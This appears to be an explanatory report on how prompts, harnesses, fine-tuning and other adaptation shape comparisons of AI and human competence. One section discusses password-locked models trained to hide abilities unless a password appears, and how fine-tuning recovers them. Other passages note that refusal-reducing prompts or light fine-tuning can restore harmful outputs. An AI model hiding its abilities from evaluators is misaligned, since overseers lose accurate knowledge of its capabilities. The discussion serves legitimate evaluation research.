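# How much task-specific adaptation to allow when comparing AI and human competence

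## What counts as task-specific adaptation?

Task-specific adaptation is anything that developers or testers do to fit an AI system to a particular task before or during a test. It ranges from a written instruction to months of further training. It affects comparisons between AI and people because the same model can earn very different scores after different preparation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on a set of puzzle games with no stated rules, the model scored 62.7% with one set of supporting software and 99.9% with another.

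A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text, a fragment at a time. The output depends on the prompt and on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed after release. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. A fact outside the window affects the output only if training has already encoded it in the parameters. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The human baseline is people's measured performance on the same tasks.

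An adaptation therefore has few places to act. It can change the prompt, the software and tools around the model, or the parameters.

### From a plain instruction to learning on the job

Seven kinds of adaptation cover most of what testers do. The human counterparts are loose ones.

| Kind | What it changes | Who supplies the information | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | The prompt | The tester | A briefing |
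| Demonstrations | The prompt | The tester, by choosing solved examples | A short practice round |
| General harness | The surroundings | Mostly the system, using tools the designer built | Everyday tools, such as a notebook or calculator |
| Harness built for the task | The surroundings, and usually the prompt | The designer | Purpose-made tools and an expert's checklist |
| Fine-tuning on related data | The parameters | Whoever selects the data | A course in the subject |
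| Fine-tuning on the task | The parameters | Whoever collects the solved tasks | An apprenticeship, or drilling on past papers |
| On-the-job learning | Stored notes, the surroundings or the parameters | The system, from its own attempts | The first weeks in a new job |

A released model's out-of-the-box score is its score when given only a plain instruction that states the task and the form the answer should take. This score is a convenient zero point for measuring adaptation, but the model may already have been adapted to the task during development. Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* lists this among the obstacles to using human tests on machines, since designers can build knowledge and selected training data into a system with one benchmark in mind. A person taking an unfamiliar exam has rarely had their whole schooling designed around it.

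Demonstrations, also called few-shot examples, are solved cases placed in the prompt before the real question. For example, a prompt might show three customer complaints, each labeled with the correct category, and then a fourth for the model to label. Demonstrations don't change the model's parameters, so their effect ends when they drop out of the context window, whereas a person who has done a practice round still keeps some benefit from it the next day.

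A harness (or scaffolding) is the software around a model that supplies its inputs, memory and tools and carries out its actions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the harness assembles a context from the task description, the list of tools and the record of what has happened so far, and the model responds with text. The harness interprets that text as an answer or a request to use a tool, runs any requested tool, handles errors, shortens the record when it grows too long, and determines whether to continue. The model has access only to the part of the job's state that the harness passes on, and it retains nothing between steps unless the harness puts it back into the context. A good model can therefore seem forgetful because the harness discarded information it needed.

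A harness is general, rather than built for the task, if the same software would serve other tasks unchanged. A file editor, a web browser and a place to keep notes are general, but a program that already contains the rules of the game being tested is task-specific. Many cases fall in between, because even a general harness needs some code to connect it to a given benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. It is hard to tell how much of that 54-point gain came from task-specific help and how much from fixing a bad fit between the harness and the benchmark.

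Another useful distinction is how many decisions a harness leaves to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) varies this on a job of collecting and cleaning records while faults occur. In the heaviest version, the harness performs every step that matters and the model only fills in slots in a template. In an intermediate version, the harness does the mechanical work and the model decides whether to retry or skip after a fault. In the lightest version, the model does everything, including writing out the finished records. The heaviest harness gave the highest average scores, but the models tied, which hid the differences between them. The lightest harness exposed those differences, but the weakest models' scores reflected simple clerical failures as well as bad decisions.

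A model can also design the adaptation. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), a teacher model writes the guidance that a student model receives during training, and no human designs or reviews it. A rule against "human help" would allow this, which is a reason to define adaptation by what it does to the system and where the task information comes from, regardless of whether the helper is human.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's parameters. Suppose the test is to find fractures in wrist X-rays. The model could be fine-tuned on related data, such as a broad collection of medical images, or on the task itself, using thousands of wrist X-rays with the fractures marked. Neither kind of fine-tuning includes the test images. Training on the test images and their answers is contamination, and the resulting score gives little information about how well the model would do on new cases.

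On-the-job learning is improvement that a system gains by doing the task and keeps from one attempt to the next. It doesn't have to change the system's parameters. A system can write down what went wrong and read the note before its next attempt, or it can rewrite part of its own harness. For example, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an entry called Continual Harness with a component that revises the system's own base policy. The task information comes from experience rather than from a designer, though a designer still had to build the mechanism that stores it.

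### Scores, costs and budgets

Zhang and colleagues write a benchmark score as a function of the model and the harness. If we broaden "harness" to any adaptation and specify the task, we can write the score as S(m, a, t), where model m is tested on task t after adaptation a. Published results often leave out the adaptation. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic evaluations of language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models (models that can work through intermediate steps before answering) disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. They argue that a claim about a model's capability without its settings is a claim about one test configuration.

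Adaptation costs something, and the adaptation budget B is the limit on what a tester may spend. The best score within the budget is the maximum of S over all adaptations that cost at most B:

S*(m, t, B) = max S(m, a, t), over every a with cost(a) ≤ B

This quantity can never fall as B rises, because any adaptation that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one. But a particular adaptation can use more resources and still give a worse result. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a benchmark of command-line tasks on which switching harnesses lowered one model's score from 57.8% to 52.1%, even though the second harness gave the model 65 times as much input text. There is less agreement on what the budget should count. Hernández-Orallo would include data, computing and human labour, but there is no agreed way to compare a week of an engineer's time with a thousand labelled examples.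 In practice, a budget has to set a separate limit for each resource or convert everything to money, which is somewhat arbitrary.

Elicitation is the search for good adaptations, and the elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the score that better elicitation would have produced. If a tester tries fifty prompts on the same questions and reports the best result, that result is partly luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that includes the British and American institutes, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators tune on one set of questions and report results on another that they have not looked at. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. *Harness-Bench* (2026) also splits its tasks when it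 compares picking one harness for all models with picking one for each. It keeps tasks that share a grading template on the same side of the split, so that the final test does not include near-copies of the tuning tasks.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Model X scores 40 on a task unaided and 60 after adaptation. Model Y scores 50 unaided and 52 after adaptation. Adapting either model takes 100 units of resources. A trained person scores 55.

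With any budget below 100, Y beats X by ten points and both score below the person. An evaluator would report that Y is the better model and that AI has not reached the human level. With a budget of 100 or more, X beats Y by eight points and the person by five, so the evaluator would report that X is the better model and that AI has passed the human level. The models are the same in both cases, and neither report contains a mistake.

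The reversal happens because the adaptation suits X far better than Y. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, measures this kind of effect by splitting the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, their interaction, and differences between repeated runs of the same model and harness. The interaction for a model and harness is their average score together minus the score predicted by adding each one's average advantage to the overall mean. In the invented example, the overall mean is 50.5. X averages half a point below that and Y half a point above, while adapted scores average 5.5 points above it. The predicted scores are therefore 55.5 for adapted X and 56.5 for adapted Y. The actual scores are 60 and 52, so the interaction is +4.5 points for X and −4.5 for Y. Averaged over both conditions, the models are one point apart, which is a poor guide to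 the gap in either condition.

Real tests show the same pattern, though less clearly. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases about banking conduct rules under each of five harnesses. The model qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four (93.6%) when the harness included a reviewer, and the least compliant (82.1%) when it could reach the bank's policy only by searching. The harness had no detectable effect on deepseek-v4.1-flash. The exact order of the models deserves little weight, because the intervals around neighbouring models overlap and the formal test for whether harness effects differ between models narrowly missed the usual standard (p = 0.07). On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repair, Zhang and colleagues report that the scores of six leading models spanned 4.9 points under one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5's score moved 9.5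 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%, when only the harness changed.

Researchers disagree about how common such reversals are. Zhang and colleagues hold that on long tasks, the harness often matters at least as much as the model when the models are of similar strength. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), however, fitted a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks and found that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the Harbor study covered a wide field of models with large differences in strength, and Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases from their claim. No harness in the study came close to making up those differences. The Harbor analysis also estimates one average effect for each harness, so a gain that appears only with particular models is mostly averaged out.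 *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that harnesses do affect scores for some pairings of harness and model, and that whether a harness helps or hurts depends on the model. Adaptation seems most likely to change a verdict when scores are close, including when a model scores near the human baseline.

### What the comparison is for

The right B depends on what the evaluation is for. The International Network's guidance says that an evaluation's purpose shapes every later decision, and three purposes matter most when comparing AI with people.

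Someone who wants to understand a system wants to know where its score comes from, so the unaided score, the adapted score, and the difference between them are all data. If adaptation raises X's score by 20 points and Y's by 2, that calls for an explanation. Whether the adaptation revealed a competence X already had or created a new one is a separate problem. Useful designs for this purpose hold the adaptation fixed across models or vary it systematically, and they record what the designer put in. Hernández-Orallo describes an option that goes further, in which developers train a system freely in an open environment, and evaluators then disclose the tasks and test it with no further adaptation.

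For an employer deciding whether to use model X, the only relevant adaptation is what the employer would actually install and what is worth installing for the amount of work there is. If the job comes up twice a year, spending 100 units may be far too much, and X is then a 40-point system. X is a 60-point system if the job comes up every hour. Under the guidance, test conditions should therefore be close to those of actual use. The person should likewise have their normal tools, which Hernández-Orallo compares to allowing calculators in mathematics exams.

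When the purpose is to bound how dangerous a model could be, the adaptation that matters may be one the tester would never deploy. Developers and regulators set dangerous-capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. If 55 were such a threshold, X would score 15 points below it in an out-of-the-box test, but anyone with 100 units to spend could then adapt it to reach the threshold. The relevant budget is that of whoever might misuse the model, and the tester has to guess it. The guidance notes that evaluators looking for the upper bound of a capability may need to revise prompts repeatedly, for instance to reduce refusals. No one can try every adaptation, however, so even if a careful search ends at 52, another adaptation within that budget might have reached 55.

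## Does adaptation reveal a competence or create one?

In the invented example, adaptation raised model X's score from 40 to 60. Perhaps X could already do the task and the plain instruction failed to show it. Or perhaps the adaptation gave X an ability it lacked, in which case some of the credit for the 60 belongs to whoever designed the adaptation. The difference also matters for safety. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability a model already has, whereas having to teach the model an ability is a higher and more predictable barrier.

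### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge that underlies an ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". The same speaker may get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because it exceeds their working memory. But an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks the competence itself.

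Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that comparisons between people and machines need to distinguish performance from competence, and takes the method from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore staged puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised, which suggests that they expected unsupported objects to fall.

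Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases, but far fewer than children with the same experience, and he never acquired the syntax. The experiment strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack a competence children have.

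Firestone calls such tests "species-fair" and draws three guidelines from studies of image recognition:

- **Give machines human-like limits.** Changes too faint for people to see can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still work on classifiers fitted with a simulated retina. The resulting pictures had visibly doglike features, and people who saw them briefly also answered "dog".
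- **Give people machine-like limits.** Some classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". They have to pick from a fixed list, however, and when Zhou and Firestone made people pick from such a list, their choices matched the machine's more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each side.** People recognize an object from a small crop of a photograph until the crop shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but they had been looking at crops chosen for people. With crops chosen for the network, Funke and colleagues found the same collapse.

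Some machine failures persist after all three adjustments. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. People need six examples to learn one version of the problem, but the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone treats this as the machine equivalent of Nim's failure.

One of Firestone's other examples is less convincing. Many image networks label a cat with elephant skin "elephant" because they rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture gave no clue, and these networks used shape instead. Firestone concludes that the texture-reliant networks could have used shape all along, but their training had never required it. This is a fair claim about the network design, but it fails for a particular trained network. By the same reasoning,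 students who learn Mandarin in a course would have understood it before they enrolled.

### What can hide a model's competence

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. This definition avoids attributing "knowledge" to software, an idea that may seem odd. The paper uses "auxiliary factor" for anything that lowers performance but isn't part of that capacity, and it describes three kinds in language models.

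The most familiar kind of obstacle is an irrelevant demand in the task. To find out whether a model tracks grammar, a tester can ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or can check which one it assigns the higher probability. Hu and Frank found that the two methods give different results and that checking probabilities often gives better ones, since a model may track grammar well but be poor at answering questions about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model that can't answer in the format of a test about other people's false beliefs still assigns the right completion a higher probability. Demonstrations can remove this kind of obstacle, as they did in Lampinen's study of nested grammar.

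Too little computation can also hide competence. Geiping and colleagues built a model that lets the tester choose how many times it repeats an internal processing loop before answering. One test item is about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because the "____ were too big". After a few loops the model wrongly favours "jars", but after more loops it favours "glow sticks". This is a clear case of revealed competence, because nobody gave the model a hint or changed its parameters between the two answers.

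The remaining kind is interference inside the network. When Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on clock-style arithmetic, it developed a general method while memorized answers were still distorting its output. Its test score reached its full level only after the memorized answers had faded.

It can be hard to tell whether a demand is auxiliary. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human performance on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet and saw performance drop, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models do badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role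 in its normal successes. That seems the right test, but applying it usually requires looking inside the model. Without such evidence, someone defending the model's competence can call almost any weakness auxiliary.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a method because people don't use it. A network with its own general procedure for addition is competent at addition, but one that relies on a giant table of memorized sums is not, because it can't work out a sum that isn't in the table. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, identifies the related bias of scoring machines against an inflated picture of what people can do.

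### Can fine-tuning count as trying?

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A model can try in this sense without having intentions. It counts as trying to add if addition best explains its output. In their behavioural test for this, the output should change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording does.

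Suppose a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model isn't adding, because it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34. Changing the numbers therefore tests whether a model is trying to add, but a model that adds carelessly can pass that test and still lack the capability.

To evaluate a model this way, the tester runs it under many conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts at the task, and checks whether the rest are reliably correct under at least one set of conditions. The tester can give each model the prompt that suits it best. Success with a prompt that contains the answer doesn't count, because the model is copying. On this account, demonstrations work partly by getting the model to try the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it is trying.

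Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters, so fine-tuning produces a second model. Any new success belongs to that second model, which means fine-tuning can't strictly count as the original model trying. They do accept the success as indirect evidence that the original model probably had the ability, if the fine-tuning was small compared with the original training. They suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard the ability was to bring out.

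Fine-tuning can change how often a model attempts a task. For example, developers commonly train models on people's preferences between answers, which makes harmful responses rarer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly leaves the ability to produce such responses intact, since a little more fine-tuning or a suitable prompt can bring them back.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt and Roger, 2024) tested whether fine-tuning could recover abilities that models were known to have. The models had been trained to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover those abilities without the password. So abilities a model already has tend to need little training to bring out, at least when good demonstrations exist. But the experiment doesn't measure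 how often a model can learn an ability it lacks with equally little training, and without knowing that, we can't infer from quick success that the ability was already there. The paper adds that the method may be unreliable when no one can supply good demonstrations, for instance because the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating. If fine-tuning fails or takes a lot of training, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacked the ability.

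*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) treats an ability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs training to acquire it. This test is easy to apply, but it can misclassify abilities, because a prompt can contain an entire textbook and a round of fine-tuning may teach only the answer format.

### Three criteria and some hard cases

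It is more promising to ask how much task information the adaptation added for the gain it produced. Donoway and colleagues give a way to measure this in bits for fine-tuning. Before the model trains on each example, record its loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer given the model's predictions. Then subtract the final model's average loss on fresh examples, and add up the differences:

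Excess description length = Σ (loss just before training on example i − final loss on fresh examples)

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. Both start with a loss of 1 bit per answer, which is equivalent to guessing, and both reach 0.1 after 100 examples. The first stays at 1 bit for four examples and then drops straight to 0.1, absorbing 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 bits. The second improves in a straight line over all 100 examples and absorbs about 45 bits. Both improve by the same amount, but the first probably only needed to learn which of its existing abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct replies, and one demonstration is enough to show which is wanted.

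The measure is limited because it depends on the training procedure as well as the model. Learning an answer format also produces rapid early improvement that can look like the release of an existing ability, so the paper recommends scoring only the answer itself. The paper works through simplified mathematical cases and leaves the empirical tests to a companion paper.

Someone who speaks no Italian can order dinner from a phrase book. The book supplies nearly every word, so the information added is large for the gain, and the criterion correctly attributes the competence to the book. The criterion is harder to apply to a safe. A four-digit combination carries only about 13 bits and lets a person open a safe they couldn't open before, yet nobody would say it had revealed a talent for opening safes. The password for a locked model can be just as short, and it does reveal a competence. The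 difference is in how many tasks the added information helps with. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule which saves bits on a small fraction of cases adds only that fraction of the saving to the average. Similarly, a combination that works on one safe in a thousand barely changes a person's average success with safes. The gain therefore has to be measured over a whole class of tasks, and the verdict can depend on whether that class is "ordering dinner" or "speaking Italian".

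Another criterion, whether the gain transfers to unfamiliar tasks, can show that a real competence exists after adaptation, but it gives little evidence of whether the competence existed before. The phrase book fails this test because it is no help once the waiter explains that the fish is finished and asks what the customer would like instead. An ARC-AGI-3 harness that worked on one game and failed on another seems similar. An evening class in Italian passes, since its graduates can handle new conversations, yet the class plainly created their competence.

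It works better to ask the narrower question of whether the gain extends to tasks about which the adaptation carried no information. If someone studies only the restaurant chapter of an Italian phrasebook and can then argue about football in Italian, they already spoke Italian. Greenblatt and Roger similarly found that fine-tuning a model to recover one password-locked ability sometimes unlocked others, including some behind different passwords. Training data for one skill could hardly have taught the rest.

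A tester can also give the same adaptation to a much weaker model and compare the gains. The phrase book helps any literate customer about equally, which suggests that the ability is in the book. Pen and paper help a student who knows algebra far more than one who doesn't. But a graduate physics course also helps physics students more than schoolchildren, even though it teaches the physics students something new. So an unequal gain shows that the adaptation relies on abilities the stronger model already has, though these may only be prerequisites for the target ability. Equal gains can also mislead if the stronger model was already near the maximum score. Gains can be unequal even with a phrase book, because a weak model that can't find the right page may gain nothing.

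No test of this kind could distinguish a large enough phrase book from a speaker. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that very different systems can produce the same outputs, so good output alone never justifies attributing a human-like cognitive competence. Harding and Sharadin accept a version of this point. Their behavioural test can't distinguish two abilities that would look the same in all conditions, so they suggest examining the model's internal states in such cases. For most evaluations, though, a phrase book that covered every situation would be as good as a speaker.

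### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

The largest experimental dispute on this question concerns a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Without being shown worked solutions, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Scores on mathematics and programming rise a lot, but researchers disagree about whether the training adds reasoning ability or draws out ability the model already had before it.

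*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, to compare models before and after training. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 256 attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. Large values of k therefore separate problems that a model rarely solves from those it practically never solves.

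The study covered mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using open models with up to 32 billion parameters. These are results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, during one of the longer training runs:

| Training steps | Held-out contest problems, 1 attempt | Held-out contest problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
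| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

First-attempt scores almost tripled on the contest problems, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell by five points. The training problems showed the same pattern, with first-attempt success rising from 9.9% to 42.5% and success within 256 attempts falling from 67.2% to 64.3%. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 given enough attempts, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

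Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but often reduces the range of problems it can solve. Because a model given so many attempts could guess some answers correctly, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. For 24 of 25 such problems from a school mathematics set, the base model had produced at least one sound line of reasoning. They also tested distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model's success rates were well above the base model's even with many attempts, as one would expect if the stronger model's solutions supplied new information.

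The evidence is good for these models, but Yue and colleagues overstate it in places. They say that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark as the number of attempts grows. Yet in their comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models beat the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, scoring 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. The margins are small and the scores are close to the maximum, so this is better read as a tie than a reversal. The claim that the trained model's reasoning already lay within the base model's range rests partly on an analysis of two problems. The base models received no demonstrations, and Yue and colleagues note that their responses were often badly formatted or nonsensical. Some of the first-attempt gain may therefore come from learning how to present an answer, which would make the training look even more like revealing a competence than creating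 one.

The dispute is partly about definitions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the probability of success is above a set floor, to exclude lucky hits. A model that improves from 1% to 50% on a problem can gain a capability under this definition, whereas Yue and colleagues would say the problem was already within its reach. Neither usage is wrong, but a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has little competence at it.

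Long problems make it even harder to tell whether training revealed a competence or created one. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. Its chance of getting all 20 right is about 0.004%, so even 256 attempts would succeed less than 1% of the time. If training raises each step to 95%, the model solves the problem on its first attempt 36% of the time. Measured by pass@256, this is a new ability, even though the base model could usually do each step.

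*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum. Yue and colleagues suggest that training stays within the base model's range because nearly all the model's attempts follow habits from earlier training, and attempts that depart from those habits rarely earn a reward. A curriculum could plausibly help because practice on easier problems might lead the model to solve harder ones occasionally instead of almost never, and those successes would then be rewarded. Each stage would only strengthen something the model could already sometimes do, yet the final model could solve problems that were out of reach at the start. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond its base, so their results don't set a limit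 on reinforcement learning in general.

When a model is compared with people, extra attempts are a form of help. Pass@256 counts a problem as solved if at least one of 256 answers is correct, even if nobody has picked out the correct one. Yue and colleagues use it to study the limits of a model's ability and say it doesn't measure practical usefulness. In programming, a user can often find the working answer by running a good set of tests. A person who submits one solution to a contest problem should be compared with the base model's 10.2% or the trained model's 28.3%, unless the model's user can recognize a correct answer.

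## How much preparation do the human test-takers get?

Researchers usually explain the task to human test-takers before recording a baseline. They may also let people practise, tell them which answers were wrong and pay them for right ones. If the model gets none of this, the study compares people who were prepared for the task with a model that wasn't.

### Practice for people and none for the models

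Sentences with clauses nested inside one another are hard to follow. In a sentence that begins "The actors that the boy behind the daughters", the next verb should be "interrupts", because its subject is "the boy", but the plural nouns on either side make it easy to choose "interrupt" instead. Lakretz and colleagues tested people on such sentences in 2021 and language models in 2022. The models did worse than chance on this pattern, which suggested that they handle nesting less reliably than people do.

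Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, points out that the people and the models were prepared differently. People began each session with 40 practice trials covering every type of sentence in the experiment, and they got feedback after every trial, even during the test. The models got only the start of a sentence. Each approach was normal in its own field.

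Lampinen therefore gave the models some preparation. For Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, Lampinen put two or eight correct sentences before each test item, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy." These demonstrations shared no nouns, verbs or prepositions with the test, and none used the hardest pattern, although people's practice trials did. A model's answer counted as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would produce a 50% error rate. The table shows error rates on the inner verb, whose subject in the example is the boy. The column headings give the grammatical number of the outer noun (actors), the inner noun (boy) and the distracting noun (daughters).

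| Test-taker | Plural, singular, plural | Plural, singular, singular | Singular, singular, plural | All singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, no demonstrations | 91.8% | 40.8% | 72.0% | 25.3% |
| Chinchilla, two demonstrations | 19.2% | 5.9% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Chinchilla, eight demonstrations | 15.8% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter model, eight demonstrations | 21.6% | 9.7% | 10.9% | 4.7% |
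| People, first encounter after practice | 53.7% | 61.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

Adding two short sentences to the prompt cut Chinchilla's error rate on the hardest pattern from 92% to 19%. The paper's table gives 15.8% for this pattern with eight demonstrations, although one caption puts every eight-demonstration error rate below 10%. When Lampinen nested the test sentences one level deeper, the worst error rate rose to 38.7%, which was still lower than people's error rate on the easier version.

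The bottom row comes from Lampinen's reanalysis of the original human data. Even after 40 practice trials, people missed the wrong verb about half the time the first time it appeared in the hardest pattern. They may have improved during the test, but only 55 people finished the experiment and each saw that pattern five times, so the trend is uncertain (p = 0.063). "Chance" is also a rough standard here, because an error in this row means failing to notice a mistake, and someone who rarely calls a sentence wrong would do badly however well they knew the grammar.

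The demonstrations probably revealed an ability that Chinchilla already had. A prompt made up entirely of sentences without nesting also brought errors on the hardest pattern well below both chance and the human rate, and those sentences could hardly have taught the model to handle nesting. Instructions like those given in a human study barely helped. A prompt presenting the sentences as examples from Chomsky helped much more, though the model still did worse than chance on the hardest pattern. Giving humans and models the same instructions therefore doesn't guarantee equal preparation. Demonstrations can also increase errors. Eight of them raised Chinchilla's error rate from 3.7% to 21.3% on the outer verb of the hardest pattern, the verb that belongs to the actors.

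The two tests still differed. The people read Italian and the models read English, and people could report a mistake at any point up to the end of the sentence, while a model had to choose at the verb. The study is therefore better as evidence against the claimed deficit than as a measure of Chinchilla's lead.

### What people do with odd instructions

Through practice, people also learn what the task is. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) examined this using a task where the right answer is "yes" if one sentence follows from another. In earlier work, models had done this task about as well with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with proper ones. That seemed unlike human behaviour, but the earlier researchers had assumed how people would respond without testing any.

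Webson and colleagues collected 597 responses online. Each person got a single test question with no practice or feedback, which made people about as unprepared as the models. When the instruction was an irrelevant remark about Middle English, people still did the inference task and got 79% right, while four models scored between 67% and 83%. People and most of the models responded differently to misleading instructions. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and so scored zero on inference. T0++ and GPT-4 ignored the question and scored 100% on inference, so their high scores reflected a failure to follow instructions. Across the full set of misleading instructions, however, GPT-4 was closer to people than T0++ was.

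In a small pilot, undergraduates answered 32 questions in a row. Eight of them were told after each answer whether it was right, and their answers were always scored on the inference task, whatever task their instructions described. One of these students, who had been told to judge whether sentences meant the same thing, soon worked out the real task, while a student with the same instruction but no feedback kept judging paraphrases. Of the students who got feedback but were told to judge grammar, one eventually found the hidden task and another stayed confused. Eight students spread over five instructions are too few to show how common each response is, but their results show that feedback can change which task a person is doing.

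Webson and colleagues say their own one-question test may be contrived, because most experiments on people include practice. They agree with Lampinen that demonstrations are usually the better way to find out what a model can do, but they would still count failures without demonstrations as evidence about how models use instructions.

### Measuring AI in human working time

In professional work, preparation can take weeks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares models with people using the time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Human working time indicates how difficult the task is, and models usually finish much faster than people.

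METR pays people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of a few very slow attempts. It then runs a model several times on every task and fits a curve:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero, so the model has a 50% chance of success when t = h.

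The original study used 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The people were mostly professionals with about five years of relevant experience. On the longer tasks, they worked in the same computer environment as the models and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

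METR designed the tasks to need little background knowledge, but its staff reviewed 50 recordings and found that people still spent time getting ready. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, they spent more than a quarter of their time looking up things they had once known. Someone who had done a similar task the day before would have finished sooner, and the task would have counted as shorter.

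### One model and two groups of people

Kwa and colleagues also compared people who knew a body of code with people who didn't. They took real problems from one of METR's own code repositories and timed both the staff who maintained it and outside contractors. Four problems have times for both groups:

| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 |
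| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 |
| 9 (second part) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 |

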